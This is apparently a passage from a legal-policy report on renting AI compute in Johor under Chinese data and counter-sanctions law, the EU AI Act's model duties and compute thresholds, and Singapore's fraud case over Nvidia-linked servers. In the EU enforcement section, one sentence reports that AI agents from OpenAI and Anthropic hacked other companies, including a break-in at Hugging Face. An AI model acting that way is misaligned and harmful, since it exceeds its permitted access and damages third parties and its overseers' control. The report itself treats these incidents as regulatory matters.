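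For a security assessment, the company applies through its provincial regulator and the CAC decides. Approval lasts three years. The standard contract is a lighter process, in which the company signs the CAC's terms with the foreign recipient and files them with the provincial regulator, along with a privacy impact assessment. Certification is the alternative to the contract, but Bird & Bird's *An In-depth Analysis of China's Network Data Security Regime Part III* described it as not yet working in practice.

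By March 2025 the CAC had completed 298 assessments, according to the official answers translated in Geopolitechs' *China Further Clarify Its Outbound Data flow Policy*. Of these, 44 involved important data, and the CAC rejected seven of the 44. Those 44 applications listed 509 separate items of important data, and the CAC approved 325 of them for transfer abroad. Item-by-item decisions are less of a problem for an AI developer than for many other companies, because the developer can drop the refused items and train on the rest.

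The network data regulations that took effect on January 1, 2025 require providers of generative AI services to manage the security of their training data. A company that gives personal information or important data to another firm for processing must also set the purpose, method and scope by contract, supervise the recipient and keep records for three years. After a security assessment, the company may not go beyond the purpose and scale it declared.

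Most of a typical training set could therefore leave China without any filing. Public text, code and product photographs rarely count as important data. Video is riskier because, if the CAC treated recognizable faces as biometric information, footage of 10,000 people would need an assessment. A few hundred hours of street video could easily show that many. It is not publicly known whether the company in the suitcase case made any filing for its video clips.

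### Article 36 and Washington's questions about customers

Article 36 of the Data Security Law bars organizations and individuals in China from giving data stored in mainland China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. The ban also applies to multinational companies in China, as Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021) explains. Violators can be fined up to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million yuan (about $750,000) if the consequences are serious, and regulators can also suspend their business. The Personal Information Protection Law has a similar ban for personal information.

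The US government expects data centers to identify their customers and those customers' direct and indirect owners. Whether this conflicts with article 36 depends on where the records are and who hands them over. A Malaysian operator that keeps its customer files in Johor can give them to BIS without triggering the article, because it is not a Chinese organization and the data is not in China. If the Beijing parent gives its shareholder list to that operator, the recipient is a private company rather than a government agency. A strict official might still object if the parent knew that the list would go into a US license application, and the text of the article does not settle this.

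The conflict would be sharper if BIS asked for records that exist only in Beijing, such as logs of what the customer trained or who later used the model, because the customer would then need Chinese approval to answer. An operator with Chinese owners could have the same problem with its own files if it kept them at a head office in China. The law firm Debevoise, in *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026), advises companies to keep raw data inside China whenever possible when foreign regulators ask for it. For a hub operator that has to satisfy BIS, this advice is counterproductive because it puts the records under article 36.

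State Council Decree 834, a supply chain security decree from the spring of 2026, may cause more trouble in practice. It lets Chinese authorities act against anyone who gathers supply chain information in China in violation of Chinese law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026). An operator that hired investigators in Beijing to find out who really owns a customer would have to consider the decree. Reading a public company register is presumably safe, but interviewing former employees or buying bank records is much riskier.

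The closest precedent is China's response to a European Commission investigation of subsidies to Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. The Commission reportedly required Chinese banks to disclose extensive records held in China. On May 15, 2026, China's justice ministry declared these demands improper and prohibited anyone from assisting with them. Morrison Foerster reads the prohibition as covering people and companies within China, while Debevoise thinks it arguably applies abroad as well. If Beijing treated a US request about a data center's customers the same way, Debevoise's reading could bar an operator in Johor from complying.

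### Penalties for obeying foreign sanctions

China has built up several overlapping instruments against companies that carry out foreign sanctions. The table lists the conditions under which each could affect a hub operator that drops a Chinese customer.

| Instrument | What has to happen | What the operator risks |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable Entity List (2020) | The operator cuts off a Chinese company without a commercial reason | Limits on trade, investment and travel to China |
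| Blocking rules (January 2021) | The commerce ministry issues an order against a particular foreign measure | A damages suit, and fines for parties in China |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (June 2021) | The operator carries out a foreign measure that discriminates against China | A damages suit and state countermeasures |
| Decree 835 (April 2026) | The justice ministry declares a foreign measure improper | A damages suit, a prohibition order or a place on the Malicious Entity List |

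Paul Hastings' *China Expands Legal Toolkit to Counter Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* describes China's blocking rules as aimed at foreign laws that improperly stop Chinese parties from doing normal business with parties in third countries. A US rule that keeps a Beijing company from renting servers in Malaysia fits that description. But the blocking rules have no effect until the commerce ministry issues an order, and the ministry waited more than five years to issue its first.

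That order, issued on May 2, 2026, forbade compliance with US sanctions on five Chinese oil refineries accused of trading with Iran. The ministry can fine only Chinese parties that disobey, including foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries. But Chinese companies that lose money can sue anyone who carries out the sanctions, including foreigners, as Squire Patton Boggs' *China Issues Its First Blocking Order* (2026) explains.

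Under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, private parties can sue without such an order. The State Council's 2025 regulations under the law list measures the government can take against its targets, including freezing their intellectual property and unpaid invoices and banning data transfers to them. China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the commerce ministry barred six US entities from dealing with anyone in China because they had supported US sanctions related to Xinjiang. The ministry is therefore willing to punish organizations for helping to carry out US policy as well as for making it.

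Decree 835 is the broadest of these instruments. Officials decide whether a foreign measure is improper by considering international law, harm to Chinese interests and whether the conduct has an appropriate connection to the country claiming jurisdiction, according to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*. The dispute over the November rule is mainly about the last factor. Washington claims jurisdiction over a server in Johor because its chip contains American technology. Beijing can answer that a Malaysian company is selling a service to a Chinese one and that no American is a party to the contract.

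After such a declaration, the government can put foreign companies that take part in the measure on its Malicious Entity List. It can freeze a listed company's assets in China, stop its trade with China and bar Chinese companies from sending it data. The restrictions can extend to companies that a listed party controls. A trade ban could hurt even a data center without Chinese customers, because Johor's Chinese-backed developers prefabricate much of their equipment.

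So a hub operator that drops a Chinese customer to comply with US rules could, on paper, face both a lawsuit and a listing. No operator appears to have faced either. Morrison Foerster's survey of the 2026 cases includes banks and a chip maker but no data center operator. The bank cases are the nearest parallel. Haiyue Energy, a state-controlled company, sent about $40 million through two US banks to a Hong Kong oil trader. The banks never completed the transfers and later reported that they had frozen the money or released it to the US sanctions office. In February and March 2026 Haiyue sued the banks' Chinese subsidiaries in Beijing and Shanghai, and both cases are pending. Haiyue was not under sanctions, and a Beijing AI company could likewise lose its servers under the November rule without being on any US list.

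Haiyue chose defendants with assets in China. A Malaysian operator with no Chinese subsidiary, bank account or staff faces much less risk, since a customer who won a Chinese judgment would have to persuade a court elsewhere to enforce it. Operators such as DayOne, which began inside a Chinese company, may be more exposed, depending on what they still own in China.

These instruments can also give Chinese AI companies only limited practical help. The order on the refineries can work because a bank in China can carry out the payment that Washington forbids. But an operator that defied the November rule might lose its supply of new Nvidia chips, which no Chinese court can replace. Pressure from Beijing is most likely to work where the chips are already installed, because an operator can keep renting those out while it contests the US position.

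### Manus and the limits of moving to Singapore

Beijing also controls what Chinese companies do with their technology, and these controls can still apply after a company moves abroad. The clearest case is Manus, an AI agent launched in March 2025 that browses the web and writes reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 the company laid off staff in China and rebranded Manus as a Singapore company, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought Manus that December for $2 billion.

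In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus and that companies making outward investments, exporting technology or transferring data must follow Chinese law. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reported Meta's reply that the deal complied fully with the law and that most of Manus' employees were in Singapore. In March the authorities barred two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China. On April 27 the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks ordered the parties to cancel the deal. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026) described the order as a brief statement.

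Meta complied, and by June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to Lee (2026), *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*. In August Manus told some users that it would delete data they had generated since the purchase. China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) reported that the founders were back in control by September, but that ownership remained unsettled amid talk that Tencent might become the largest shareholder.

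Beijing blocked the sale of Manus, a company registered in Singapore, because its founders and technology came from China. That is hard to reconcile with Beijing's objections to American "long-arm jurisdiction". The US headquarters rule also applies regardless of where a company is registered, but it depends only on the location of the head office and the ultimate parent, while the Manus review was based on the company's origins. Singapore's government could not protect the deal because Chinese officials could put pressure on the founders directly.

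The case matters to Chinese AI companies that might leave China to escape the US limits. If a company moved its head office and its ultimate parent to Singapore, the US limit on remote access would no longer cover its rentals. But Beijing might treat the move as an unlawful export of technology, and it has already shown it will act after a sale closes. The outbound investment regulations that the State Council published on June 1, 2026, give officials another ground to intervene.

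Beijing has also limited purchases of the chips themselves. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed for China. That September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Officials gave these instructions privately, so outsiders can't easily tell how strict they are at any given time. The instructions concerned purchases, and a company that rents servers in Johor buys no chips. US and Chinese limits on China's chip imports may therefore have made renting abroad more attractive.

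### Beijing's answer to the November rule

Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry urged Washington to "correct its erroneous practices" when BIS restated the headquarters rule at the end of May 2026. The ministry threatened nothing specific. It responded more strongly to the November rule. On November 17, the day after BIS released that rule, the ministry said that the United States was interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion the same day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions “typical economic coercion”* (2026).

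Washington persisted, and the rule took effect two days later. Beijing does not appear to have taken any countermeasure against it by early December. It has some reasons to wait. The two presidents were about to meet in Shenzhen, and a trade truce that cut tariffs is due to end in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*). The grace period for existing data centers also has not ended, so few Chinese customers have lost their servers yet.

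If Beijing does act, the effect on the hubs will depend on the measure it chooses. In August it answered a series of US restrictions with tighter controls on drone exports and a review of imported printers. Another package like that would affect American companies but not operators in Johor. If Beijing instead declared the November rule improper under Decree 835, from that day every operator that dropped a Chinese customer to comply with the rule would be violating Chinese law. Beijing would then be penalizing companies in Malaysia and Singapore, with whose governments it has reason to stay on good terms.

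### The example data center under Chinese law

When the Beijing customer stores its training data on a server in Johor, this counts as sending the data abroad. If the data is public text and code, the customer needs no approval. If the customer adds chat logs from three million Chinese users of an earlier product, it needs a security assessment unless it first removes everything that could identify them. The approval would cover a particular recipient and purpose, so if the operator later split the work among three unlinked halls to stay under the US threshold, and another company owned one of the halls, the customer would probably have to apply again.

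Chinese law makes it easier to serve the German customers. Their questions might go to the firm's engineers in Beijing for processing, with the answers sent back to Germany. The 2024 provisions exempt personal information that a company collects abroad, processes in China and sends out again, as long as it adds no personal information or important data from China during processing.

The Beijing parent can probably provide its ownership records for the operator's US license application without breaching article 36. If BIS also asked what the model was for and the evidence was in Beijing, the parent would need Chinese approval to hand it over, and that approval might not come before the February deadline.

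If BIS refuses the license and the operator cuts the customer to 94 servers, the customer could sue in a Chinese court for the cost of replacing the other 162. The operator's best defense may be a contract clause that lets it end the service if it cannot get a license. Morrison Foerster advises companies with Chinese business to check such clauses and the choice of governing law. Whether a Chinese court would honor the clause is untested, and a judge could see it as an agreement to carry out American sanctions.

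## What the EU AI Act asks of models trained in a hub

The operator in Johor could lose its supply of chips under US law and face a lawsuit under Chinese law, but it faces much less risk from the EU. The main duties in the EU AI Act, the bloc's main law on artificial intelligence, fall on companies that provide AI or use it in their work, and a company that only rents out chips does neither. Its customer may well be a provider, though, and a provider needs some information that only the data center has.

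### When a data center operator becomes a provider

The Act defines "operator" to cover six roles: provider, deployer, product manufacturer, importer, distributor and authorized representative (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the law). According to the law firm Freshfields, the importer and distributor roles apply only to AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot, and not to the general-purpose models inside them.

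A provider develops a system or model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. In the example, the Beijing firm trains the model, names it and sells it, so it is the provider. The Johor operator supplies servers, electricity and a network connection, and its business fits none of the six roles.

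The operator would become a model provider if it trained its own model and sold access to it in Germany, or paid a laboratory to build one and sold it under the operator's brand. If it built a booking assistant around the Beijing firm's model and sold it to European hotels under its own name, it would be the provider of an AI system, and the Beijing firm would remain the provider of the model. An operator that heavily modifies someone else's model can also become the provider of the modified version.

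Hosting is harder to classify. Suppose the operator lets European customers pay to run freely downloadable models in Johor. A company can place a model on the market through a cloud service, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. But by definition, a provider must also have developed the model or had it developed, and a host has done neither. If the developer already offers the model in Europe, the host is not the first to supply it, so the operator is probably not the provider. If nobody has offered it there before, the definition fits the case badly, and a regulator or court would have to decide who the provider is.

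Article 25 comes closer to covering the rental business itself. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, to have a written agreement with third parties whose services or components the system uses. The agreement must set out the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A data center that runs such a system every day could plausibly be one of those third parties. A data center that only trained the model has a better argument that it is not, because the finished system no longer uses its service. The July 2026 amendments postponed these duties to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

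### How the Act reaches a model trained outside Europe

Article 2 applies the Act to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, regardless of where the provider is located or where it trained the model. A Beijing firm that trains a model in Johor has the same duties as a French firm that trains one in Paris once customers in Germany can buy access to both models.

For AI systems, *Article 2* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also covers foreign providers and deployers if people in the EU use the system's output. A Malaysian agency that uses a chatbot to write reports for a Munich client could therefore be a deployer under the Act even if it sells no AI in Europe.

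The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the training run itself needs no EU approval. It also excludes models that a company develops and uses only for scientific research. However, the Commission's FAQ also counts a model as placed on the market when a company uses it internally for processes essential to a service it sells to others, or in ways that affect the rights of people in the EU. Under this reading, the Act might cover a Chinese shopping site that uses its own model to decide which German customers get refunds.

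### The duties of every model provider

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model by its ability to do a wide range of tasks, which is difficult to measure. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model therefore normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single calculations on numbers with a fractional part) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A speech transcription model can exceed that number and still fall outside the definition because it does only one task. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The 2,048 chips in the example would pass 10²³ operations in about 34 hours, so almost any language model that a customer trains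 on a cluster of that size will qualify.

Article 53 gives the provider four main duties. The provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting publishers' decisions to opt out of having their work used for training, and publish a summary of the training content.

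Under article 54, a provider from outside the EU, such as a Beijing firm, must appoint an authorized representative in the EU before it puts the model on the market. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why.

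Providers that release a model under a free and open-source license, and publish its weights, architecture and usage information, do not have to appoint an EU representative or prepare the technical documentation otherwise required for regulators and downstream developers. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk.

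### Training time and the 10²⁵ threshold

Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning that it is advanced enough to affect the whole EU market, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will. The notice must include the estimated computing power and how it was calculated, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A company that has rented a cluster for a run of known length may be able to predict the total before training starts, so its notice could be due months before the model is finished.

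If a model is above the threshold, it is up to the provider to argue that it is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

How long a cluster takes to reach the threshold depends on the number of chips, N, each chip's peak speed in operations per second, P, and the share of that speed that the training run achieves, u:

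time = 10²⁵ ÷ (N × P × u)

With the H100's 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and an assumed 40% of peak, the example gives:

10²⁵ ÷ (2,048 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 12.3 million seconds ≈ 143 days.

A cluster exactly at the US licensing threshold of 12 million TPP has a combined peak of 7.5 × 10¹⁷ such operations a second and would need about 386 days. The result is sensitive to the assumed share:

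| Cluster | Days at 30% of peak | Days at 40% | Days at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 H100 | 190 | 143 | 114 |
| 2,048 B200 | 84 | 63 | 50 |
| 12 million TPP | 514 | 386 | 309 |

The US threshold applies to a data center's computing power at any one time, while the EU threshold applies to all the computation that went into one model. A customer that split its training among three unlinked data halls to avoid the US threshold would still have to add up the computation from all three under the EU rules. A small cluster that runs for long enough will also reach the EU threshold.

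Unlike TPP, the Act counts operations the same way whatever the bit length of the numbers. An H100 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a company that trained entirely in 8-bit would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 71 days at the same 40%. The cluster at the US threshold would need about 193 days, so it would take more than a year only with 16-bit training.

Article 55 adds duties for the provider of a model above the threshold. The provider must test the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its "physical infrastructure" against cyberattacks. For a model in Johor, much of that infrastructure belongs to the data centre operator.

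### What the provider must document, and who has the facts

Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation, adjusted to the model's size and risk. Several items depend on the data center:

| What the provider has to document or protect | Where the facts are in the example |
|---|---|
| Computing used, for example in operations | Customer's training logs, checked against the operator's records of chips and hours |
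| Training time | Both companies |
| Energy used, known or estimated | Operator's electricity meters |
| Type, origin and selection of training data | Customer |
| Architecture, number of parameters and design choices | Customer |
| Security of the physical infrastructure (above 10²⁵ only) | Mostly the operator |

A 143-day training run at the example's 2.6 MW uses roughly 8.8 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, not counting cooling. The customer doesn't see the meters, but Annex XI lets a provider that doesn't know its energy use estimate it from the computing used. The provider can therefore comply without the operator's help, though its figure will be less accurate.

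A customer in Beijing cannot itself control access to a hub's server room or screen the staff, so it has to require these security measures by contract.

The Act imposes no general duty on the operator to cooperate, and under the rules for general-purpose models the Commission can fine only the model's provider. A careful customer would therefore ask for metered energy readings, records of chip types and hours, a right to audit security, and prompt notice of any break-in. It would also copy the records before the lease ends, because its representative has to keep the documentation for ten years and the operator may replace its servers, sell the data hall or go out of business long before that.

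An operator that offers these terms as standard could sell them to every customer with European sales. The extra cost is probably small, since the operator already meters electricity and logs server use. The US limit on remote access also gives it a reason to track how much computing each customer uses and who owns that customer.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model and request access to it, including source code. It can also require a provider to fix a problem, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 must comply by August 2, 2027.

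According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the EU published amendments to the AI Act on July 24, 2026, and they took effect three days later. The amendments moved the deadlines for high-risk systems but did not delay the duties for models. They also gave the AI Office new powers over certain AI systems, including on-site inspections and daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Those powers do not cover model providers as such, but a firm that sells a chatbot built on its own model may be subject to both the system powers and the model powers. For models, the Commission can request documents, access and corrective measures, but none of these powers lets EU officials enter a data center in Johor.

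The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. In September a Commission spokesman, answering questions about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By mid-October the AI Office was reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies, although lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those incidents (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

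This is fast for a new regulator, but the regulator's capacity is limited. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The regulator also depends on what companies disclose. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in a Chinese business daily). Checking a Beijing firm's account of a training run in Malaysia would be even harder.

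### Do the three sets of duties conflict?

EU and US duties rarely conflict. Supplying the computing requires a US license, and the EU requires a record of how the provider used it. The Beijing firm can comply with both, and the operator's log of chips and hours helps with each.

Honest records made for one regulator can be evidence for another. Annex XI does not require the provider to name the data center, but a provider that reports 10²⁵ operations in 143 days reveals an average speed of 8.1 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. That is more than the peak 16-bit speed of a cluster at the US threshold. If the firm trained in 16-bit numbers at one site, its filing would show that the site was above the threshold and that its operator might have needed a license.

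Article 78 requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and allows it to share such information with a foreign regulator only under a confidentiality arrangement. A firm with a lawful rental should be able to accept this, but a firm whose operator has ignored the US rule has a reason to understate its computing to the Commission. The EU could therefore get worse information even though no EU duty conflicts with a US one.

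EU and Chinese law could conflict, because article 36 of China's Data Security Law might cover requests from the AI Office. It is unsettled whether the AI Office counts as a foreign law enforcement body, but it can investigate and recommend fines, and the Chinese term for law enforcement commonly covers administrative regulators as well as police. Beijing's order in May against helping the Commission's subsidy investigation of Nuctech suggests that it would readily treat EU regulators as foreign law enforcement bodies.

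Whether article 36 applies depends largely on where the documents are when the AI Office requests them. The authorized representative must keep a copy of the technical documentation in the EU, which the firm will have sent abroad as part of ordinary business before any investigation began. The AI Office can get that copy without asking anyone in China. Training logs in Johor are also outside mainland China. A firm that plans ahead can therefore meet most of its European duties without triggering article 36, as long as the documents contain no important data that needed an export assessment.

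The planning fails when the AI Office asks for more than the standard file. The firm would need Chinese approval to hand over source code or internal test results that exist only in Beijing. It could face a European fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover if it waited too long, and a Chinese fine or a suspension of business if it answered without approval. It could leave the European market, but it would still be liable for earlier breaches. Model evaluations are easier, because the AI Office can test a model through an ordinary online interface without copying any files from China.

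The public summary of training content could also expose a firm's data transfers. If it mentioned chat logs from millions of Chinese users, China's internet regulator would learn that personal data had gone to Johor. This would not be a problem for a firm that had done the required security assessment, but a firm that had skipped it would have to either publish an incomplete summary in Europe or reveal the transfer to the Chinese regulator.

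### How Chinese developers have responded

Model providers can show that they comply with the Act by signing the Commission's voluntary code of practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Refusing to sign is not a breach, but a provider that doesn't sign must show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's requirements. Meta refused to sign in 2025, so refusal is not limited to Chinese companies.

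No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025. That is weak evidence about compliance, since a company can write the documentation and appoint a representative without signing. DeepSeek's response to Italy's data protection authority in January 2025 reveals more about attitudes. When the authority asked what personal data its chatbot collected, the Hangzhou developer replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The case concerned privacy law and came before the AI Act's model duties applied, but a company with paying customers in Germany would find the same answer hard to defend under article 2 of the Act.

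Chinese developers that publish their models' weights have a stronger legal position. Below 10²⁵ training operations, the open-source exemption may leave them with only the copyright policy and the training summary, if they meet its conditions. One condition in the Commission's guidelines is that the developer doesn't charge for the model, which could exclude the firm in the example because it sells access. Above 10²⁵ the exemption no longer applies, but enforcement is harder because the Commission can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. It can order a provider to withdraw a model, and European cloud companies would probably then stop offering it.

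## Singapore's prosecution over 917 servers

Prosecutors in Singapore have charged five people and six companies over servers that may have carried Nvidia chips through the country to Malaysia. Breaking another country's export controls is not in itself a crime in Singapore, and the main charges are fraud and money laundering. The court has not yet decided any of them.

### From an anonymous tip to five defendants

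The case began with an anonymous tip that servers leaving for Malaysia might contain Nvidia chips. On February 26, 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). The next day prosecutors charged three men.

Two of the three men, Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, were the chief executive and head of sales of the Aperia Group, a Singapore technology business. Prosecutors accused them of conspiring to deceive Dell, and a week later added a charge over Super Micro, another American server maker. The pair allegedly promised Super Micro that only the authorized recipients would get the servers (Chua, 2025, *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*). The third man, Li Ming, a Chinese national who controlled the company Luxuriate Your Life, allegedly lied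 to Super Micro in 2023.

On March 3, home affairs minister K. Shanmugam said that Dell and Super Micro had supplied the servers to Singapore companies, which sent them on to Malaysia. He said only that the servers "may contain Nvidia chips" and that the government did not know whether they had stayed in Malaysia, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam* (2025). On March 13, prosecutors valued the alleged offenses at more than US$390 million, with US$250 million of that linked to Wei and Woon, according to Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips* (2025), which leaves about US$140 million for Li.

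The next charge came more than a year later, on April 2, 2026, when prosecutors accused Jenny Lim, Aperia's chief financial officer, of joining the conspiracy against Dell (Singapore Police Force, *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud*, 2026). In July they added Asus as a third allegedly deceived supplier and raised the number of fraud charges against each Aperia executive to eight. They also charged four companies, the first to face prosecution in the investigation. Prosecutors say that between November 2023 and February 2025 the executives repeatedly made the false claim that an Aperia company would be the servers' end user.

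The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) also reports that police seized about S$1 million from bank accounts and barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million (US$43 million). Prosecutors allege that Wei paid for the bungalow partly with S$38 million in criminal proceeds.

On July 6 Wei pleaded not guilty to all 11 charges against him. Li had not indicated a plea by then, The Edge Singapore reported. Wei's lawyers called the charges against him "misconceived", and the Aperia companies deny wrongdoing, according to Wiki.sg's *Aperia Group Nvidia chips fraud case*, which compiles press reports. Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or the three server makers of anything.

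The fifth defendant, Shi Bingzhe, appeared in court on November 13, 2026. Shi was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial, both Singapore companies. Together, the companies bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, and Shi faces 41 charges, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). *Singapore Executive Faces Money Laundering Charges in Nvidia-Linked Case* (Boult, 2026) dates the purchases to between May 2024 and February 2025 and values them at more than US$100 million.

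| Defendant | Role at the time | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei | Chief executive, Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 3 of money laundering |
| Aaron Woon | Head of sales, Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Li Ming | Controller, Luxuriate Your Life | 2 of fraud, 3 of other offenses |
| Shi Bingzhe | Officer of Superphi and NJ Global Financial | 41 of money laundering |
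| Three Aperia companies | Buyers from Dell, Super Micro and Asus | 8 of fraud in total |
| Luxuriate Your Life | Buyer from Super Micro | 2 of fraud |
| Superphi and NJ Global Financial | Buyers from Aperia International | Money laundering |

Prosecutors treat the servers as the proceeds of Aperia's alleged fraud, so they count buying them with reasonable grounds to suspect their origin as money laundering. Shi is not charged with lying to a supplier. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) reported that he allegedly consented to offenses that the two companies committed.

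The computing power of the 917 servers is unclear. If each had eight H100s, they would contain 7,336 chips, about three and a half times as many as the example data center. But US$100 million for 917 servers is about US$109,000 each, and a server with eight H100s usually sold for well over twice that. Either the true total is much higher than US$100 million, or many of the servers were cheaper models. The 917 servers are only part of the case, since prosecutors had linked US$250 million to Wei and Woon before adding Asus.

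The court will have to decide whether the Aperia executives made the statements, whether they knew them to be false and whether the suppliers relied on them. In Shi's case it must also decide what a buyer in that position had reason to suspect. What happens to the house depends on whether prosecutors can trace the S$38 million to a crime.

### Why the charge is fraud

Prosecutors brought the fraud charges under section 424B of Singapore's Penal Code, which carries up to 20 years in prison for each charge. Shanmugam explained fraud as making false statements to get someone to do something they otherwise would not have done. Prosecutors say Dell would not have supplied the servers if it had known they were for someone else.

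US law affects the case indirectly, by giving Dell a reason to question its buyers. Under American rules, suppliers of advanced chips are expected to check their buyers, as Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, told parliament in February 2025. A buyer in Singapore who lies during those checks may commit a crime there, even though exporting the same server may be lawful.

Shanmugam at first described a different fraud, in which companies misled Singapore's agencies in customs papers about the servers' final destination. Customs officers were also investigating possible offenses under two trade laws. The charges announced so far rely on neither theory, which probably makes them easier to prove. Prosecutors need to know where the servers went after Malaysia to show that a customs declaration gave a false destination. They can show that Aperia was not the end user by showing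 only that it passed the servers to someone else, and the alleged sales to Shi's companies would establish this for 917 servers.

Prosecutors therefore don't have to prove that any chip reached China. *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips* (Hess, 2026) describes the case as rerouting servers to China, but the police did not name a final destination in their statements on the charges.

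Singapore's export control law, the Strategic Goods (Control) Act of 2002, requires permits to export, transship or broker weapons and listed dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses), and to send controlled technology abroad electronically. The list follows those agreed by groups of countries such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. The act also covers unlisted goods meant for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

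The United States set its TPP limits on AI chips unilaterally, so a chip that BIS classifies as 3A090 is not automatically a strategic good in Singapore. A server may still be on Singapore's list because of another technical feature. None of the charges in this case is under the act.

Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan drew the same distinction in parliament in February 2025. Chua reported that the government will enforce export controls that countries agree on together, but has no legal duty to enforce those that one country imposes alone. It still expects companies to take such rules into account, and says it does not condone firms that use their association with Singapore to get around them. Singapore Customs repeated this in a circular in April 2025. The expectation carries no penalty in Singapore, so a company that ignores US rules without deceiving anyone risks its reputation and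 its supply of chips, but it does not risk prison there.

The same approach applies to goods unrelated to AI. In June 2026, prosecutors charged three companies and three people with falsely declaring the origin of mattresses bound for the United States, apparently to avoid American import duties, according to Singapore Customs' *Three Companies and Three Individuals Charged Over Alleged Scheme* (2026). Singapore does not collect American duties, but it can punish false statements made to its own officials.

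This policy suits a trading hub that does business with both Washington and Beijing. Prosecutors can say they are protecting sellers from deception, whatever the seller's nationality, and China's laws against carrying out foreign sanctions do not easily apply to such a case. But Singapore's enforcement depends on what a company said, while Washington cares about where the chips are and who uses them.

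### Sales billed to Singapore and chips delivered there

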